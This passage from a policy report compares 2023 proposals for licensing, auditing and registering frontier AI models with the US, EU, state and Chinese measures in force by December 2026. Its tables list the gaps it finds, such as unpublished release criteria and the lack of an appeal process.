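| Duties after approval | Keep meeting the standards | Commitments that Anthropic negotiated to have the controls lifted |
| Appeal | Not specified, although the paper asked what checks and balances would prevent abuse | No procedure in the June order, and limited review of export controls in court |

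The lack of published criteria matters most. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it, and the nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A developer cannot design tests for a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. Conner points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

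The system the government adopted also differs from the proposals in expertise. Anderljung and Korinek had suggested a new federal regulator, perhaps within Commerce, that would draw on the government's AI Safety Institute. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards, but it has no power to approve or refuse a model. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and called its approach "almost vibes-based".

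Anthropic and Conner both accept that the government should sometimes be able to block a model. Anthropic wants a transparent process set out in a statute. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The 2023 proposal had left these safeguards for later.

China has required a form of approval before release since August 2023. Companies offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. The review focuses largely on content, including political content, so it was not designed to find dangerous capabilities.

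### Auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

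The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. In the meantime, an auditor can start learning how a company works but can't yet check it against the standards. The commitments resemble the voluntary certification that Anderljung and colleagues expected to be useful but insufficient. Internal controls could help with all three problems if the standards cover testing, safeguards and security. But the controls will help with unexpected capabilities only if auditors also ask how a company looks for dangers that are not on its list.

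| Tool proposed in 2023 | Nearest measure in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | EU notification above 10²⁵ FLOP; New York's registration of large developers | A compulsory federal report in the United States, and a public or confidential list of models and their known abilities |
| Required safety standards | Testing and security duties in the EU; published safety plans in California | In California, standards that companies do not write for themselves, and a duty to look for unforeseen dangers |
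| Outside scrutiny | Auditors under the White House Accord | Compulsory audits in the United States, which begin in Illinois in 2028 |
| Voluntary certification | The White House Accord | Finished standards and a certificate that a company can lose |
| Supervision with penalties | The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | A federal supervisor in the United States, and state fines large enough to deter the biggest companies |
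| Deployment licence | US control over the release of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | A statute written for the purpose, published criteria, an expert regulator and a right of appeal |
| Development licence | None; the EU requires notice and California requires information about security and internal use | Any requirement for permission to train |
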